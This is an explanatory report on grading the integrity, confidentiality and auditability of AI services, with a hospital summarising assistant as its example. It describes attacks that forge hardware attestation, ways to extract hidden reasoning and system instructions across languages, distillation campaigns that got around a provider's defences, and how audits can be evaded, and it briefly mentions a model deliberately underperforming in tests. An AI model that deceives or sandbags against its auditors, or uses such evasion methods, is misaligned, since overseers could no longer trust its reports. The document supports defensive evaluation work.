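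2. The measured software hashes the weights and standing instructions and adds those hashes to the record. Without this step, the same approved software could load any model.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number. The chip puts it in a report with the hashes and signs the report with a key that should never leave the hardware.
4. The hospital checks that the signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the random number is its own, and that the hashes match those of the declared version.
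5. The hospital opens an encrypted connection to the key named in the report and sends the letter.

Someone still has to publish the correct hashes and show which software each one represents. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source components, so that outsiders can inspect the code behind a hash. Protection slows the model modestly. In their test of Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip, it cut throughput by about 15% with a single request and 3% with 64 at once.

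If all five steps work, the host can't load a different model undetected. The hospital then has to trust the manufacturer's hardware instead of the host, and researchers have repeatedly broken that hardware's security.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts what it stores, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. By watching for repetitions, the researchers recovered the key used to authenticate Intel's attestation reports. *TEE.fail* (2026) puts the cost of the device at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for an earlier setup. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own while running a language-model application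 without protection.

The attacked machines had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a hospital that accepted only fully patched hardware would still have believed the reports. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel continued to exclude such physical attacks from the threats it promises to protect against. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations.

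A cheaper attack followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that makes the memory silently discard new data, so the processor keeps reading old values that still decrypt correctly. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX technology, but the effect on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, was more limited. The board costs under $200, and the attacker needs brief physical access and control of the server's software, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Both companies again replied that physical attacks are out of scope.

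Whether that reply is good enough depends on whom the hospital distrusts. If the vendor rents machines in a large cloud company's data centre, the vendor's staff probably can't reach the memory chips, so attestation is still useful evidence that they haven't tampered with the system. If the vendor owns the building, its staff have the access these attacks need. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify where a machine is or accept only listed processors known to be in secure places.

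Some attacks need no physical access. ETH Zurich's Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious host forge AMD's reports through the firmware that starts the machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time, and AMD issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack that forged reports on the same AMD technology. Buyers should therefore ask which firmware versions the checker accepts and how quickly it rejects vulnerable ones.

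The connection in step 5 is also a weakness. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's report while the client sent its data to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems.

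### Recomputing answers

An independent checker can also rerun the model, which avoids relying on the host's hardware. The host records each letter, the settings and the summary, and the checker uses the same weights to repeat a random sample. If the host falsified 20 summaries in a month and the checker repeated 5% of all that month's summaries, the chance of catching at least one false summary would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, provided the checker can recognise it as false.

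A checker can feed the recorded summary through its own copy of the model and test whether the model could plausibly have chosen each token. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because different chips and software round numbers differently, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Cai and colleagues set two models always to pick the most likely token, which should remove the randomness, but over 100 prompts their own copies never exactly matched commercial services. The plausibility test still lets a host make small changes that look like rounding, and it requires the checker to see patients' letters.

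### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the host convince the hospital that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. The host first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running the model with those weights on the given input produced that answer. Faking a proof should be computationally infeasible, even for someone who owns the machine.

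The obstacle is how long a proof takes to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an existing proof system, on Llama-2-7B. Each proof took 388.3 seconds to generate and 2.36 seconds to check. By comparison, the slightly larger Llama-3-8B produced its first token in about 0.07 seconds in Cai's test, though on different hardware. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds of proving per pass through the model. At that rate, with one proof per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

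More recent results are still far from practical for normal service. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed an average of 526 seconds on 32 processor threads for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, on a text of only 16 tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, excluding an earlier, slower step that commits to the weights. However, that system is designed to prove how a model was trained, and the figure covers only some of the operations.

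The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The hospital can check these in about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. Checking one path also gives weaker evidence than proving the whole computation, because tampering elsewhere in the network might go undetected.

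Even a complete proof covers only the computation. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) explicitly excludes poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. A host could also alter the hospital's letter and then produce a valid proof for the altered version, which the hospital would miss unless it checked that the proof refers to the letter it sent.

### Marks that travel with the text

A summary may later reach a patient's file or another hospital, where nobody can repeat the original checks. Content credentials are signed labels that record where a file came from and what happened to it. If someone edits the content, the signature no longer matches. But text copied into another program usually loses its label, so a missing label proves little.

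A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a text's word choices, so it can survive copying, but rewording weakens it. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider may use the same watermark for several models, in which case it identifies the provider but not the model. Watermarks can also interfere with other checks, because they change the model's word choices enough for Gao's test to detect.

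### Applying the illustrative grades

The illustrative four-grade scale of evidence would apply as follows to the claim "The summary on the ward's screen is exactly what version 3.2 of the assistant, with its declared model and instructions, wrote from this letter."

| Grade | Evidence for the claim | What could go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor names its model and says that it verifies signed files | Any swap or edit |
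| 2 | The vendor checks signatures whenever a server loads the model, and runs a published substitution test | Swaps that the vendor conceals, and evasion the test doesn't anticipate |
| 3 | Outsiders send disguised requests over several months and adapt them to likely evasion | Rare swaps, a close relative of the model, and edits to individual summaries |
| 4 | Attestation or a proof ties each summary to the declared weights, instructions and letter, the system signs the text before it leaves the protected area, the ward's software checks the signature, and an outside reviewer confirms the design | Failures outside the stated scope, such as physical attacks on the hardware |

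At grade 3, the provider should publish how many requests outsiders tested and the smallest share of substituted responses they could reliably detect. Finding no substitution in 200 requests would be strong evidence that the provider hadn't swapped in a model from another family, but weak evidence that it hadn't swapped in last year's version of the same model.

Grade 4 includes a signature because attestation alone does not protect the output after it leaves the server. Ordinary web encryption protects text only between two machines, so a reseller in the middle decrypts it and could change a dose before passing it on. A ward that checks the signature would detect the change.

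An attestation grade also has to specify whom it protects against. A reviewer can examine a claim such as "Grade 4 against the vendor's staff, with machines in another company's data centre". After TEE.fail and DDRop, a vendor that keeps the machines on its own premises couldn't support that claim on the affected hardware.

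## How can confidentiality be graded?

A summary can come from the declared model, unaltered, and still reach someone who has no right to read it. An AI service also holds several secrets, and a provider may guard one well while leaking another. The hospital assistant has four:

- Model weights: a thief who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards.
- Training data: if the vendor trained the model on patients' letters, it may repeat parts of them or reveal whose letters it learned from.
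- User conversations: these contain the letters that doctors submit and the summaries they get back.
- Operator instructions: this is the standing text in which the vendor tells the model how to behave.

Stolen weights mainly hurt the developer and, if the model is dangerous, the public. Leaks of training data and conversations are a greater risk to patients.

### Model weights: RAND's five levels

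RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level specifies the attackers a system should be able to stop and a rough minimum set of measures for stopping them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
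| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, attack tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

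RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and asked experts which attackers could use each one. A defence is generally first required at the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it blocks.

The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Guards at the data centre are little use if a researcher keeps a second copy of the weights elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' laptops. That practice would already fall short of SL2.

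RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND also says that its lists are not a complete standard, so a developer that claims SL3 still has to provide evidence.

The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, and an example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. If a research site lets out only 100 megabytes a day, a thief using the whole allowance would need about 27 years to extract the weights. But a public service that sends 10 million two-kilobyte answers a day has to let out 20 gigabytes daily, and a thief who could fill all that traffic with weights would need only 50 days.

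### How secure are the leading developers?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the model's security was aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. It excluded state-backed programmes and sophisticated insiders, although RAND's SL3 includes insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND's levels as targets for models with certain dangerous capabilities, though this doesn't mean the company has reached them.

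In late 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, Anthropic acknowledged that it needed to invest more in defending against advanced state attackers, while OpenAI said it had several layers of protection. The reported level is plausible given Anthropic's 2025 statement, but buyers can't inspect the assessments behind it.

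RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. A task force that includes security staff from AI companies has since begun to write a standard for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", which are each inside a single building and run only approved and signed code. The enclaves belong to a network with no outside connections, and physical limits on outgoing data should prevent theft even if other defences fail.

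The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the first draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. Current chips fall short of SL5. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a computer's main processor for some of their protection, and commercial suppliers don't promise to stop physical attacks.

A hospital couldn't use a model on this network, because the network supports only training, development and internal use. If the developer also ran the same weights in a public service, a thief could try to steal that copy. RAND calls for more research into how developers could serve models to customers at SL5.

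### Copying a model through its public interface

An attacker can imitate a model without breaking into a server. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies legitimately do this with their own models, but a rival can also collect answers through fake accounts. The resulting model has different weights but some of the original's abilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September, it reported campaigns by seven developers and attributed the largest to Alibaba (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*). At its peak, that campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts.

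That is at most about 860 exchanges per account, which a busy company's software could also generate. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on requests from the same login, but an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. However, US agencies have made similar accusations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies named six Chinese firms and said GPT, Gemini and Grok were also targets.

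The scale of a distillation campaign is hard to establish from outside. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's earlier figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic's later figure, for May to July, is over 151 million, or about 1.6 million a day. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have got better at detecting it.

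The attackers also adapted to the defences. Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, is especially useful for training, so Anthropic returns a coded reference instead of the raw text. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

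Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods leave attackers with around 90% to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic made these measurements itself, and they can't include copying it failed to detect. A 90% cut also may not protect the model, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these attackers collected.

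A more useful test would have an outside team train an imitation of the system with a stated budget and number of accounts, then measure how good the imitation is. A count of banned accounts doesn't show how well someone could imitate the system, which is what the provider wants to prevent.

### Training data: extraction

Language models memorise some of the text they train on. Researchers test for this by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues in the original words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to extract 14 books from four commercial models. In most cases the output reproduced at least part of the first chapter near-verbatim, though it often diverged from the book after that. The continuation step typically cost less than $1 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

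The paper warns that these results can't be used to rank the models or to judge how much they memorise in general. A model may also be less likely to memorise a patient's letter than a famous book, because the letter might appear only once in the training data and the book many times. Even so, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which attackers extracted hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. It also describes work in which researchers got around the safeguards of deployed commercial models and extracted text word for word on a large scale.

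A single failed attempt is weak evidence, because models choose their words partly at random. If a model reproduces a letter with probability q on each independent attempt, the number of attempts an attacker needs for a probability p of success is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

For q = 0.1% and p = 95%, n is about 3,000. A vendor that tried each letter ten times would almost certainly miss this leak, but a patient attacker with an automated script would probably find it. The result therefore has to include the number of attempts, as it does for jailbreaks.

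### Training data: membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a patient's letter tries to learn whether the model was trained on it. Level 3 of AISVS calls for vendors to simulate this attack. In one of the strongest versions, LiRA, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the letter and some without. The attacker then measures how well the target model predicts the letter's words and checks whether it behaves more like the models trained with the letter or those trained without it.

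In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran the LiRA attack on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

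Hayes and colleagues note that earlier research had already shown that attacks without reference models are brittle. A vendor could therefore choose a weak attack to meet the AISVS requirement that such attacks do little better than guessing. Strong attacks require the tester to train many models, and the largest commercial models are far bigger than those in this study, so it remains uncertain how exposed the commercial models are.

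The AUC also averages over all the texts, so a low value can hide a few patients whose letters the attacker can identify with near certainty, perhaps because they describe a rare disease. A more informative measure is the share of members the attacker can find while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, the method of adding noise during training, puts a mathematical limit on that share. For any possible result, it guarantees that:

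P(result with the letter) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the letter) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. Now let the result be that the attacker declares the letter to be in the training data. If it was, this is a true positive, and if it wasn't, it is a false positive. The guarantee becomes:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

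At ε = 1, with δ negligible and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker can detect at most 2.7% of members. This limit applies to every attack on the trained model, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The attacker can still learn something. Suppose the training data includes the letters of 1,000 out of 2,000 patients. The attacker would wrongly list about 10 patients as included and could correctly list up to 27. A patient on that list would have up to a 73% chance of being in the data, compared with 50% before the attack.

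At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a 1% false-positive rate the formula's limit on the share of members an attacker can detect is far above 100%, which rules nothing out. But an attacker who accepts only one false positive per 100,000 non-members can detect at most about 3% of members. A vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has therefore told the hospital very little.

The vendor also has to say what counts as one record. If ε is 1 for each letter, a patient with ten letters in the data has a combined ε of 10, which at a 1% false-positive rate again gives no useful limit. A hospital should ask for a guarantee per patient.

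Strong guarantees usually make a model less capable. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. A vendor could avoid much of this loss of capability by not training on patients' letters, which also removes the risk of leaking them through the weights. Neither choice protects letters that the assistant reads after training.

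### User conversations: promises and technical barriers

Many providers promise to delete conversations after a set time or not to store them at all. Customers usually can't check whether they do, and a court order can override a promise to delete. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a copyright case, including ones users had deleted. The order did not affect business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

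A provider can also pass conversations to another company. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. DeepSeek reportedly did something similar. Some forwarded conversations contained names, email addresses and working passwords. If this is true, Moonshot and DeepSeek breached output integrity as well as confidentiality, and their customers had no way to notice.

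Anthropic's account also describes what individual users had asked for, which shows that its staff could examine the forwarded conversations. A hospital that doesn't want the vendor's staff to read its letters needs a service whose design prevents this.

Apple announced such a design, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. Apple describes the process as follows:

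1. Apple records a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite, and publishes the software for inspection.
2. The phone checks attestations from several servers and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.
3. Another company relays the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
4. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

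The servers have no remote login that would let Apple's staff watch requests, and only approved types of log entry can leave the servers. Apple also tries to prevent attackers from steering a chosen person's requests to a particular server, so that someone who broke into one server would see some people's requests but couldn't easily choose whose.

Outside researchers can inspect the published software and look for a way to extract data. Such inspection provides much better evidence than a privacy policy, but users still have to trust Apple, because it designs the chips and the attestations are only as reliable as those chips and their keys. A hospital service built the same way would also need to protect whatever it stores afterwards. If the vendor saved every summary in an ordinary database, its staff could read them.

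### Why secret instructions shouldn't earn a grade

Operators often tell the model not to reveal its instructions. But the model has to read them to follow them, so a user may persuade it to repeat them. A filter that blocks exact copies can miss a paraphrase or translation. One of the developers in Anthropic's report extracted Claude's hidden reasoning by asking for it in other languages, and the same method could work on instructions. Users can also infer many instructions from how the assistant behaves.

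Revealing an AI system's standing instructions should make little difference to its security. OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications advises developers not to treat these instructions as a secret or a security control, and Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps. If a hospital assistant's instructions contain a database password, the vendor should move the password to a part of the software that the model can't read. If they tell the model not to open hospital employees' records, the database itself should refuse the model access to those records.

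A reviewer can test confidentiality by assuming that the system's instructions are public and asking what an attacker could then do. Any harm the attacker could do counts against the grade for protecting the records or passwords involved. A vendor may still want to keep its wording from competitors, but that is a commercial interest, and grading it would reward the vendor for hiding weaknesses. Secrecy can be a minor extra obstacle to attackers. For example, RAND's SL2 measures include adding private text before a user's request, alongside dozens of other protections.

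### Applying the illustrative grades

On the illustrative four-grade scale, a provider's description supports grade 1 for any of these secrets. The table shows what could support higher grades.

| Claim | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and insiders can't copy the weights | The provider tests its own defences | An outside team with access to the design tries to steal them within a stated budget | Hardware limits outgoing data so that a full copy would take years, and an outsider verifies the limit |
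| Rivals can't build a good imitation through the interface | The provider measures known campaigns | Outsiders try to train an imitation within a stated budget | No known method for a service open to the public |
| Nobody can tell whether a patient's letters were in the training data | The provider runs published attacks | Outsiders run strong attacks and adapt them to the model | An outsider verifies differential privacy with a small ε per patient |
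| The vendor's staff can't read conversations | The vendor tests its access controls | Outsiders with ordinary staff access try to read planted letters | Attested software gives staff no way to read them, and an outsider confirms the design |

The grade rates the evidence that a system can stop the attacker described by its RAND level. "SL3, grade 2" would mean that the provider claims to stop criminals and insiders and has tested this itself. RAND's SL3 measures include the outside testing that could raise the grade to 3. For SL5, no testing firm could imitate an attacker with 1,000 experts and $1 billion, so the evidence would have to come mainly from the design.

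A single confidentiality grade would often mislead. Suppose an outsider has verified strong differential privacy for the hospital assistant's training data (grade 4), but the vendor only promises that its staff won't read conversations (grade 1). An average of 2.5 would understate the protection of the training data and overstate that of the conversations. Reporting the lowest grade is safer for patients, but it hides the good protection of the training data and gives the vendor no credit for improving anything except its weakest point.

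Model weights make a combined grade harder to interpret. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, so a grade for their secrecy doesn't apply. For a closed model, poor protection of the weights might worry a government far more than a hospital. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five levels for technical know-how, separate from RAND's scale for model weights. An employee can sometimes give away such know-how in a short conversation.

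A scheme could publish a grade for each secret and, if buyers need a single figure, report the lowest grade among the secrets that belong to users and patients. Weight protection would have its own entry, with the RAND level beside it. Separate entries would also show trade-offs between protecting different secrets. For example, a provider that can't read conversations may find it harder to spot a rival copying its model.

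## How can auditability be graded?

Auditability depends on whether the service keeps records of what it did and whether outsiders have enough access to check those records and the provider's other claims. A provider can do well on one and badly on the other. An investigator can't use complete logs that the provider refuses to hand over, and even full access to the provider's offices won't reveal how the assistant wrote a summary in March if nobody recorded it.

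### What a log has to hold

Suppose a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin after a doctor relies on the hospital assistant's summary of a letter. An investigator needs to know whether the letter mentioned the allergy, whether the model left it out and whether anyone changed the summary afterwards. A transcript of questions and answers may not show this, because the assistant is an agent that also searches records, calls other software and sends messages.

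| What to record | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Assistant 3.2, the hash of its weights, and whether a fallback model replied | Which model wrote the summary |
| Instructions and settings | Version 14 of the standing instructions, with all filters on | Whether the vendor had changed anything since the last test |
| Inputs | The referral letter and two older letters that the agent retrieved | Whether the allergy was there for the model to read, and whether a letter contained hidden instructions |
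| Tool calls | A search of the medication database, with its exact terms and results | What the agent did and what it got back |
| Approvals | The doctor who released the summary, and the text on her screen at the time | Whether a person had a chance to catch the mistake |
| Outputs | The full summary, plus any draft that a filter blocked | What the model wrote before anyone could edit it |

Each entry also needs a time, a running number and a case number that links it to the others. The log should include tool results as well as calls, because a prompt injection can arrive in a search result, and an entry that reads only "searched medication database" would not show it. Running the letter through the model again is a poor substitute for a log, since the model may include the allergy the second time.

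A log this detailed contains another copy of the patients' letters, which could also leak. The vendor can reduce this risk by storing only a hash of each letter while the hospital keeps the letter itself. An investigator can later hash the hospital's copy and compare the result with the stored hash. Someone could identify a short, predictable letter by hashing likely versions of it, so the software should mix in a random value that only the hospital keeps. This works only if the hospital keeps its copy, because nobody can recover a lost letter from its hash.

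### How a hash chain exposes edits

An administrator could change an old entry in an ordinary log without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such edits visible by calculating each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can show the principle. In this invented example, a toy hash multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The assistant writes 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and the vendor later edits the log to hide the mistake.

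| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter 204 arrives | 204 | 204 |
| Summary gives 50 mg, which the vendor changes to 5 mg | 7 × 204 + 50 = 1478, so 478 | 7 × 204 + 5 = 1433, so 433 |
| Doctor 381 approves the summary | 7 × 478 + 381 = 3727, so 727 | 7 × 433 + 381 = 3412, so 412 |

The edit changes every later hash, but the vendor can recalculate them all to make the edited log consistent. The hospital can detect the edit only if it already holds the original final hash, 727. If the vendor sends the hospital the newest hash every hour, the vendor can rewrite without detection only the entries made since it last sent a hash.

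The vendor could easily fool the toy hash by also changing the doctor's number from 381 to 696, which would bring the hash back to 727. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

Even a perfect chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged, such as an email the assistant sent by a route that bypasses the log. It also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. A dishonest vendor could keep two chains and show one to the hospital and the other to the regulator. The two would discover this only by comparing hashes.

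Independent records can expose some of these gaps. If the hospital's mail server received 1,000 messages from the assistant and the log lists 997, three log entries are missing. The vendor can also send every tool call through a single gateway that writes a log entry before it carries out the action.

### What Article 12 of the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it.

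The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A provider could argue that times, error codes and version numbers are enough, although nobody could tell from them why an allergy was missing.

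Other articles require providers and the organisations using their systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. An injured patient might not complain until more than six months later. Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain or any other specific protection against edits.

The July 2026 postponement moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital that wants useful logs should specify in its contract what the logs must contain, how long they are kept and how they are protected.

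### What different kinds of access let an auditor establish

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only send requests and read the answers, from white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations. They call access to code, documents, data and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box" access. The table combines white-box and outside-the-box access as full access and adds a partial level between black-box and full access.

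| Access | What the auditor can establish about the assistant | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: requests and answers | A particular poisoned letter makes it omit an allergy | Whether other letters would work, and why a failed attack failed |
| Partial: also sample logs and the ability to switch off safeguards | Whether the model or a filter stopped the attack, and whether the log recorded it correctly | Anything outside the samples |
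| Full: also weights, code, internal documents and staff | Whether every route for outgoing messages requires a doctor's approval | Systems that the vendor conceals, and model behaviour that nobody can yet predict from the weights |

Testing a model with its safeguards switched off shows how much harm it could do if they failed. Brundage and colleagues consider these tests essential for estimating the worst case.

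Access to the code is more useful than access to the weights for checking many security claims. An engineer can read the part of the assistant that sends messages and check whether it enforces approval, which no one can determine by inspecting billions of weights. Weights are more useful for other questions, such as whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests.

### The AI Assurance Levels

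Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. The levels combine access, time and methods, and each level includes the access that lower levels provide.

| Level | Duration | Access | Typical tests | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off, and some internal information | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red teaming and interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
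| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to several systems, samples of logs, incident records and staff from different departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming, and checking that the audited model is the one in service | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision or process | Continuous automated monitoring, and accounting for computing power to find undisclosed training | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or involves several parties |
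| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, and inspections at short notice | Hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips, and checks by several independent teams | New evasion techniques, and unknown flaws in cryptography |

Each level supports a different kind of conclusion. After a three-week AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, an auditor could repeat the tests behind the decision to release a particular model and confirm that the company followed its own release rules. At AAL-3, an auditor could conclude that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

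When Brundage and colleagues published the levels in January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in protecting their secrets. With significant investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

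Rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

Like any assurance level, an AAL grades the audit, not the service's protection, so auditors working at AAL-2 could find that any employee can read patients' letters. A vendor that advertises "audited at AAL-2" without publishing the auditors' conclusion omits the information the hospital most needs.

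The levels also suit a different kind of company from the hospital's vendor, which may have 20 employees and rent its model from someone else. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on interviews and a rubric of good practice, which could suit smaller organisations better. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, then interviewed six experts about it. This is early evidence that assessors can use the method, but interviews and documents alone would not reveal whether someone can alter the logs.

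### Checking claims without handing over secrets

Developers want to keep their weights secret from auditors, and auditors want to keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. An ordinary test through the developer's own interface exposes the questions. Trusted execution environments can protect both the weights and the questions, because each side can send its secrets into a protected area that neither can read.

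Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such an environment as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor check an attestation of the software in the protected area.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test questions and code.
3. The software runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the questions and the code. Anyone can find the statement in a public log.
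5. When a customer later uses the service, another attestation shows that the audited model produced the answer.

The last step connects the audit to the service the hospital uses. Without it, a vendor could submit a carefully protected model to the auditor and run a cheaper one on the ward.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversations.

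| | Protected run | Unprotected run on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.84 tokens per second | 202 tokens per second |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The protected run therefore cost about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with unprotected ordinary processors. Much of the cost comes from those slower processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected run.

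The protocol lets a developer have a compressed model audited and then offer the full one, on the assumption that the two are close enough. The compressed model was 7.5 percentage points less accurate on one test. Part of that gap may come from other settings, but it is still a good reason to audit the exact version in service.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside a protected NVIDIA H100 chip. The test used private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and a private set of questions about harmful content in Singapore. In 2024, some of the same people had tried the method only on GPT-2, a small open model, with five rows of test data.

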